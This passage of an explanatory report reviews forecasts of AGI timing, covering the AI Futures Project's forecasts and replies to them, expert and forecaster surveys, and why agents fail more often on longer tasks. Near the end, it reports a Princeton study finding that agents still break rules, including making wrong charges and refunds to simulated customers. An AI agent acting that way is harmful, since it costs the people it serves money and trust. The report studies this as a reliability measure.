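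OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the best model scored 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. The scenario correctly described the agents of 2025 as personal assistants that struggled to find users, while more specialised coding agents began to change programmers' work. It also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen.

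This is a good record for a detailed story about a fast-moving technology, even considering that the authors graded it themselves. But it covers only the part of the story in which existing trends continue. The forecasts of SAR and TED-AI depend on the later part, in which AI research becomes automatic and progress accelerates sharply, and the record so far doesn't test that part.

Uplift, which matters most for that later part, was among the measures furthest behind the scenario's pace in August. By November, the group put the closely related effect of AI on the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. Agents probably didn't improve that much in three months, so most of the difference seems to come from new estimates of how much agents help. This suggests that the estimates are still too unstable to support a forecast precise to the month.

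The agreement among methods is also weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. In August, the same forecasters chose the values for all three methods, and the model used the same projections of computing power and software progress with each, so an error in those projections would shift all three AC dates together. The group admitted that its members might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before choosing values for uplift. The November methods all rely on information about Anthropic's recent progress, much of it from METR's study or the company's staff, so their similar dates are largely different interpretations of the same evidence.

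Redactions also weaken METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who takes the acceleration very seriously, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

### Replies to the November forecast

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasters should expect powerful AI sooner, but put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, Mowshowitz would still be surprised if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also thought the forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing similar progress.

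Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, makes a more detailed objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research. An AI that can run a laboratory might still lack data about medicine, sales or law, and collecting those data could take years. METR's results therefore give no reason to expect TED-AI soon after SAR. The AI Futures Project itself describes the step from research ability to general ability in its model as very rough, so this is a strong argument against the 35% to 65% forecast, though not against SAR in 2027.

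Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, a model by Greenblatt predicts that progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. Dividing METR's figure of 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 for everything else, including AI.

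The last part of the argument concerns the uplift that staff report. Tadepalli had earlier shown that AI could explain most of the acceleration if it made each researcher seven times as fast, but now considers that figure implausible. It would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. This follows if making every researcher *s* times as fast is worth as much as having *s*² times as many researchers, because a company could then give up a share of

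1 − 1/s²

of its staff in exchange. For *s* = 7, the share is 98%.

OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. By the same formula, those agents make researchers only about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt's model predicts that a speedup of this size would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster.

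The comparison has limits. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI's question compared the newest agents with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Anthropic's unreleased models may also help more than OpenAI's do. Still, asking what people would give up is probably a better test than asking how many times faster they feel, and the gap between 1.3 and 7 is large enough to cast doubt on the reported uplift and any date that depends on it.

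Naam argues that the forecasts fail a more direct test. The length of research tasks that agents at OpenAI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Naam finds a similar gap in data from Google. This is a stronger objection to forecasts based on time horizons than to the November forecast, which relies more on the pace of Anthropic's progress than on task length. Agents could speed up a company a good deal while still needing a researcher to step in every few hours.

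Models by other authors have given later dates. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that GATE, a model from Epoch AI, predicted AGI in 2034 with its median settings. GATE estimates how much computing power AGI would need by comparison with the human brain, then calculates how automation would speed up progress towards that amount. Because it doesn't use agents' results, it is more independent of METR and Anthropic than the AI Futures Project's own methods, but its estimate is older than the evidence of 2026. A similar model by Tom Davidson originally predicted 2040. Updating it with the actual growth in computing power and algorithms moved its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

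### The effect of slowing down

The assumption that nobody slows down became more important on November 30, when Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by six weeks. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

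Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the group's model to estimate the effects. The six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. A 14-day wait for every new model would postpone SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, beginning in January 2027, would postpone SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five.

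Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In these simulations, waiting periods of the length Amodei proposed change the dates by less than the group's forecasts moved between August and November.

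## What do surveys of experts and forecasters predict?

Most surveys give later dates for AGI than the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect AI to take over AI research completely in 2027. In spring 2026, the median member of a large expert panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033, and the head of Google DeepMind expects it by about 2029. These people define AGI differently, made their forecasts at different times, and vary in how closely they follow AI. Most of them have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve. None of the surveys included a question on whether agents are the route to AGI.

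### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the same group of people, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and there were 339 of them when the institute published its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters, who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier geopolitical tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth round of questions, or wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

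For this wave, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The definition is demanding because it covers every such occupation, so an agent that beat nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and programmers but only half of all psychotherapists would not qualify. A system that a company used internally but did not sell would not qualify either. A footnote to the results has a different wording, under which the system must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

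Panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then estimated when this will happen, assuming that it does. The median expert gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80%, but their median year was slightly earlier, at 2047.

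The year 2050 is therefore not the date by which the typical expert thinks AGI is more likely than not. To remove the assumption, the later percentages have to be multiplied by the first:

P(AGI by a given year) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by that year, if before 2100).

This gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The calculation is approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

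The question was also about the panel's opinion, which might lag behind the technology. If a qualifying system went on sale in 2035 but the panelists didn't agree that it qualified until 2038, the correct answer would be 2038.

Panelists also forecast AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Over roughly the same period, the longest 50% time horizon that METR had measured rose from about 3 hours to at least 12.

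### How accurate have recent forecasts been?

The panelists also forecast METR's 80% time horizon. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the increase that experts had expected by the end of the year had already happened.

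Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in that time would mean one doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original trend, although growth had since sped up. The panel's median forecast for 2030 was an 80% horizon of eight hours, which would mean even slower growth after 2026, with each doubling taking about three years. Some panelists may have expected progress to slow sharply, and others may have guessed the two figures separately without checking what growth they implied.

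In November, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon has grown at that rate since May, it passed eight hours in about October and will be close to 14 hours at the end of the year, four times the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours. This is an extrapolation, and the figure could be lower. In October, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that a forecast of six hours, still well above the experts' figure, was on track.

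The experts had made a similar mistake in the fourth wave, which covered AI research and ran in November and December 2025. They forecast scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. The test was small, however, since 33% meant five problems out of 15, and earlier models had already solved three between them. Forecasts also varied considerably, and a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

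Todd, a member of the panel, compared forecasts from several groups with the progress of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted faster progress than most, but still underestimated it. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

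Todd's explanation is partly mathematical. When a benchmark score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it rather than add to it, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. After six months it is 4%, and a forecaster who expects it to keep gaining two points every six months will predict 10% at the end of the second year, when the actual score will be 32%.

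Other forecasters were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. They were fairly close on a test of computer use and a test of software repair. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they were 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and some expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on a skill that criminals could use.

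These errors suggest that the panel's date for AGI is too late, but they don't show by how much. Benchmarks consist mainly of tasks whose results can be checked, on which agents have improved fastest, whereas the panel's definition of AGI covers every kind of office work. A forecaster whose date for a mathematics score was three years too late may have made a much smaller error about when AI will do a psychotherapist's job. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

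### What AI researchers have predicted since 2016

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers similar questions since 2016. In its 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". It gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116.

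This 69-year gap is hard to explain, since an occupation consists of tasks. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may have imagined some jobs, such as priest, staying human even after machines could do them better, and that they may not have thought carefully about the questions. Other answers support the second explanation. The same researchers gave a 25% chance that machines would do every task better than people by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. These answers are inconsistent, because an AI that does every task better than people can also do a researcher's tasks.

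A newer survey in the series, from December 2024, appeared only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% of whom replied, and analysed 1,580 responses. The date for all tasks had moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098:

| Year of survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply |
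|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

Researchers' estimates of the time until general intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT.

The researchers have also repeatedly underestimated progress. In 2022, they expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027, and a year later they expected it in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI could do this by 2024 at the latest, and perhaps in 2023. In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

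The sample probably makes the predicted dates somewhat too late. AI Impacts found the researchers it surveyed through papers published in 2023, and the leading AI companies now publish less, so their employees, who use unreleased models, are probably underrepresented. All the answers also predate the coding agents of 2025 and 2026.

### Has any survey asked about agents?

None of these surveys directly tests the claim that agents will become AGI (the destination claim) or the claim that agents will do the research that produces it (the builder claim).

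The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the most relevant survey, of 475 AI researchers, in March 2025. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would achieve AGI. The research firm AIMultiple notes that the survey did not ask when AGI might arrive.

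The 76% figure comes from a question about scaling that did not mention agents or tools, so it is not clear evidence against agents. Some respondents might have taken "current approaches" to mean training larger models on more text, while others might have included reinforcement learning and a harness full of tools. In the same month, Todd counted agent scaffolding, meaning the software in a harness, among four drivers of progress that would keep working until 2028, and called agents "the next stage of scaling". A respondent who agreed with Todd would have included agents in "current approaches".

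Even the respondents who had agents in mind were judging early ones. OpenAI's o1, released three months before the survey appeared, could complete tasks that take people 40 minutes about half the time. Voss links the researchers' doubts partly to a shortage of good training data. This shortage is a strong objection to training on human text, but a weaker one to agents that learn from experience.

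The AI Impacts surveys bear only indirectly on the builder claim. Researchers surveyed in 2023 thought there was about an even chance of an intelligence explosion, a very rapid acceleration of progress, after machines could do every task. The builder claim concerns an earlier period, when agents can do much of AI research and perhaps little else.

LEAP's fourth wave was about AI research, but its questions covered benchmark scores, hiring, company values and data centres. In the eighth wave, the institute asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, so panelists could have mentioned agents, but its summary of the wave does not include the answers. The next two waves covered catastrophes and cybercrime (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) and health, growth and life satisfaction (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

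A useful survey would separate the two claims. Respondents could estimate the chance that the first AGI will be a language model in a loop with tools, and then the share of the research behind it that will be done by agents. A respondent could reasonably answer 10% to the first question and 90% to the second.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that publishes people's forecasts and keeps a public record of their accuracy. Nearly 2,000 people have forecast when the first general AI system will appear. In February 2026 they gave it a 25% chance of appearing by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2020 the median forecast was 50 years away, but over the year to February 2026 both dates moved two years further into the future.

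For the question to resolve, one system has to pass four tests. It must convince expert judges that it is human in a two-hour conversation that can include images and sound. It must assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. It must average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%. And it must solve, on the first attempt, at least 90% of a set of programming problems like those used in job interviews.

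80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict in one way and too loose in another. The model car test requires a capable robot, and robotics lags behind other areas of AI, so an AI that could do every office job but could not control a robot would fail. None of the tests requires the system to work independently for days or to have an original scientific idea, so a system could pass all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

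The forecast is therefore of limited use for judging agents. Current models can already handle the exam and the interview problems, so the date now depends mostly on the conversation and the car. If coding agents improved tenfold next year but robots did not improve, the forecast might hardly change.

### What company leaders and others expect

Leaders of AI companies usually give earlier dates. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

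Shane Legg, who still works at DeepMind, uses a lower threshold. Legg's "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do. On November 25, 2026, Legg put the chance of such an agent before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. The two forecasts are compatible, because an agent could meet Legg's threshold without being able to derive general relativity, which most people could not do.

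Both Hassabis and Legg work for Google, which sells AI and benefits when customers and investors expect a lot from it. Nathan Benaich, of the investment firm Air Street Capital, also has a financial interest. Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, published on October 8, 2026, ends with nine predictions for the next 12 months. The last is "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich gives no definition, so nobody will be able to grade the prediction fairly. Benaich graded the ten predictions in the previous year's report and found that two came true, five partly came true and three were wrong.

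Kwa, the METR researcher, has given a later date. In a simple model that METR published in February 2026, Kwa predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032. This milestone covers only one field, so AGI in Hassabis's sense might come later still. METR does not sell AI, but Kwa's forecast is nine months older than METR's study of Anthropic.

Company leaders' financial interest is a reason for caution, but they also know more than outsiders about models still in development. Todd found that they had been only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. If the same factor of one to three applied to Hassabis's forecast, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. That range is a rough guide at best, because Todd's rule comes from near-term predictions, most of which continued existing trends.

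### Why the dates differ so much

| Who | When | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Typical human cognitive abilities | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 to 2029 |
| Thomas Kwa | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | About 2032 |
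| Metaculus | February 2026 | Four tests, one needing a robot | 2033 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Top-decile work in every non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2098 |

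Different definitions of AGI explain part of the spread in forecasts. An agent in 2029 that can learn and do most things an ordinary office worker does, though not as well as the best specialists, might meet Legg's definition. It would fail LEAP's because it does not beat the top professionals, and Metaculus's because it cannot build a model car. Legg and the median LEAP expert could agree about everything this agent can do and still give dates for AGI that are 20 years apart.

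But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. The AI researchers forecast a stricter milestone than LEAP's experts did, since "every task" includes physical work and allows no exceptions. They also answered 16 months earlier, when AI was much less capable. Both differences should have made their date later, but it was eight years earlier than the LEAP experts' date.

The wording of the questions may be one reason the forecasts differ. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do something, while LEAP required a commercial product and the agreement of a majority of panelists. Wording can have a large effect. In 2024, the gap between the dates forecast for "tasks" and for "occupations" was still 56 years, which is larger than the gap between Benaich's date and the one LEAP's experts gave.

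Another likely reason is that LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, who may expect new technology to spread slowly. In the tenth wave, the median LEAP expert forecast that advanced economies would grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. That is more than double the recent rate, but modest if by then AI can do nearly all office work better than most professionals.

Two older forecasts show more clearly how predictions depend on who makes them, because both used the same definition of AGI as Metaculus. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. Some of the difference comes from the release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts, and some from who made them. The first group knew less about AI, and their forecasts of how much computing power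 companies would use for training had already proved wrong. People who thought AI was important were more likely to join the second group. 80,000 Hours finds a weakness of this kind in every group it reviews, and concludes that expert opinion can neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

When a survey was taken matters more than usual in 2026. LEAP's AGI forecast is from April and May, before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution and METR published its study of Anthropic. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports in November that some experts have since changed their minds and now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. We don't know whether the typical panelist's view has changed as much, because the institute has not published a newer AGI forecast. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 74% of the panelists who answered both times changed their rating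 of AI's impact by no more than one point.

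## Why do agents fail more often on longer tasks?

Agents fail more often on longer tasks mainly because a longer task gives them more chances to make a mistake they don't fix. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Some models also make more mistakes once their context contains earlier ones. Agents have become far more reliable at tasks of any given length, but the tasks they can complete half the time are still longer than those they can complete almost every time. Checks and retries can narrow this gap when there is a reliable way to tell good work from bad.

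### How small errors add up

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, the success rate is about 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500.

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this argument against language models in general. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. LeCun reasoned that if each token has a small chance of taking the answer off course, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with its length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that such calculations assume every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it, and that the model never corrects itself.

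The second assumption is false for today's agents. A coding agent that breaks a program usually gets an error message when it runs the tests, and can then fix the fault. If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance that a step does lasting damage is (1 − p)(1 − r), and n steps succeed with probability

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ.

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time (p = 0.99) and recovers from 90% of its mistakes (r = 0.9), only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, so the agent completes 100 steps about 90% of the time.

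But an agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. If it books a table for the wrong Friday, the confirmation looks much like one for the right Friday. In their review, Zhu and Cai found weaker evidence that agents can recover from errors than that they can take a wider range of actions.

By the same arithmetic, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the tasks an agent can complete about ten times as long. If the agent doesn't repair its errors, the number of steps it can complete half the time is ln(0.5) / ln(p), where p is its accuracy per step. This gives about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues argue that progress can therefore look slow on short tests while time horizons grow exponentially.

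### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied this idea to METR's time horizons, which give the length of a task as the time skilled people need for it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If T50 is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is then

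S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

An agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

The formula also gives horizons at other levels of reliability. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes.

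If an agent were equally likely to fail at every point in a task, Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of about 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours. METR's estimate was 3 hours 6 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 also had shorter 80% horizons than a constant failure rate predicts. This suggests that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, with agents failing more often than predicted on tasks well within their 50% horizon and less often on tasks far beyond it.

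The figures for Mythos Preview alone can't show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes implies a 50% horizon of 9.6 hours, which is inside METR's confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR also reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement.

### Does the danger fall as a task goes on?

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard with a formula that lets the hazard change during a task:

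S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ).

The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. Every model's value was significantly below 1, which persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord also noted that if a person and an agent with a κ of 0.6 both had a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the person's lower κ would mean completing 31% of 64-hour tasks, compared with 20% for the agent.

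People's success seems to fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. In METR's original data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. If the hazard were constant, the success rate at 12 hours would be only 0.4%, because 12 hours is eight half-lives. Ord's first paper mistakenly gives 6.25%, so the contrast is greater than Ord thought. People might be better at repairing early mistakes, or the data might combine people of different ability.

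A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's hazard appear to fall even when it is constant within each task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent completes about 47% of ten-hour tasks, nearly all of them easy. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, it would complete only 22% of 20-hour tasks (47% squared), but it completes about 44%. Real tasks do vary in difficulty. In OpenAI's records of its own research, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

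Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it applies to METR's curves. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Mythos Preview, the curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. Zhao also simulated tasks that differed in difficulty but whose hazard stayed constant during each task, and the kind of formula Hamilton used gave a κ of about 0.53.

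Repeated attempts at the same task provide better evidence. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises, the two short successes are more likely, because neither attempt reaches the riskier later part. Zhao compared these probabilities in METR's records and found no evidence that the hazard falls. For the five best models in METR's older data, two successes in a row were common enough to suggest that it rises. In the newer data, the main analysis suggested the same for nine of the ten best models, but none of the ten showed this result when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people on.

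Even if agents clearly fail more often on longer tasks, the cause could be that mistakes pile up as they work, or that longer tasks are harder for them in ways that human working time doesn't measure. To tell these apart, researchers need to test the same task at several lengths.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues had already run such an experiment, using a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge could not explain the errors. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns.

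The models' accuracy at each step also fell as the task went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant p. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues changed the models' earlier answers in the record. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the context caused some of the decline. When they inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy at turn 100 was lower still, and it dropped further as they inserted more errors. This may be because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which could be another error when the record is full of them.

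Larger models completed more turns but were no less affected by errors in the record. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer were not affected, and they could also carry out many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

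Nearly all of today's agents use reasoning models, so this weakness probably explains few of their failures. Keeping a running total is also unlike most work, because each earlier mistake is just a wrong number. An agent that misunderstands a customer's request on the first day of a project may spend a week on consistent, well-reasoned work that rests on that mistake. The experiment doesn't test whether reasoning protects agents from this kind of error.

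### Succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent can repeat its successes. τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customers' refunds and bookings, introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. The older measure pass@k is the probability that it succeeds at least once. If pᵢ is the agent's success rate on task i, and attempts are independent, then

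pass^k = average of pᵢ^k

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k.

Two agents can both succeed on 50% of attempts and still differ in reliability. If the first always completes half of the tasks and never completes the other half, its pass@8 (the share of tasks it completes at least once in eight attempts) and its pass^8 (the share it completes all eight times) are both 50%. If the second has an even chance on every attempt at every task, its pass@8 is 99.6% but its pass^8 is only 0.4%. A company could use the first agent without supervision for the tasks it always completes, but the second would be useful only to someone who could recognise its successes.

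Real agents are somewhere between the two, and perhaps closer to the first. Zhao reports that, in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts had been independent. Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's calculation that the longest tasks on which agents have an even chance of succeeding four times out of four are, on average, a little under half as long as the ordinary 50% horizon.

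*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, considers more than whether an agent succeeds repeatedly. It draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to distinguish four aspects of reliability. Consistency means behaving the same way each time, and robustness means coping with small changes in wording, data formats or tools. Predictability means that the agent's confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. Safety concerns how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this does.

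The researchers tested 15 models on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant. Each model attempted every task five times. They also reworded each task five ways, changed the format of tools and data, and made tools fail 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents coped well with broken tools, but many still did worse when given the same instructions in different words. On repeated attempts at a task, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order.

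Agents' confidence became more accurate on average, but this didn't always help to identify their failures. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence in every result, its confidence is accurate on average but can't be used to decide which results to check. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than older ones at telling their successes from their failures. Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were minor, although wrong charges and refunds remained common.

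The consistency score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. A model that goes from failing every time to succeeding three times in five therefore drops from 1 to 0.04, although it has become more useful. This may partly explain why smaller models often scored as well as or better than larger ones. It doesn't explain the sensitivity to wording, which the researchers measured separately. They also used only one harness for each benchmark, and they used only 26 τ-bench tasks because the others in the set they drew on contained errors.

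### Is reliability catching up?

The newest models in the Princeton study are from mid-2026, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or its successors. In OpenAI's more recent records of its own research, unaided success at least doubled between March and October 2026 on tasks of two to eight hours. Some of this may not be real improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. In September, OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

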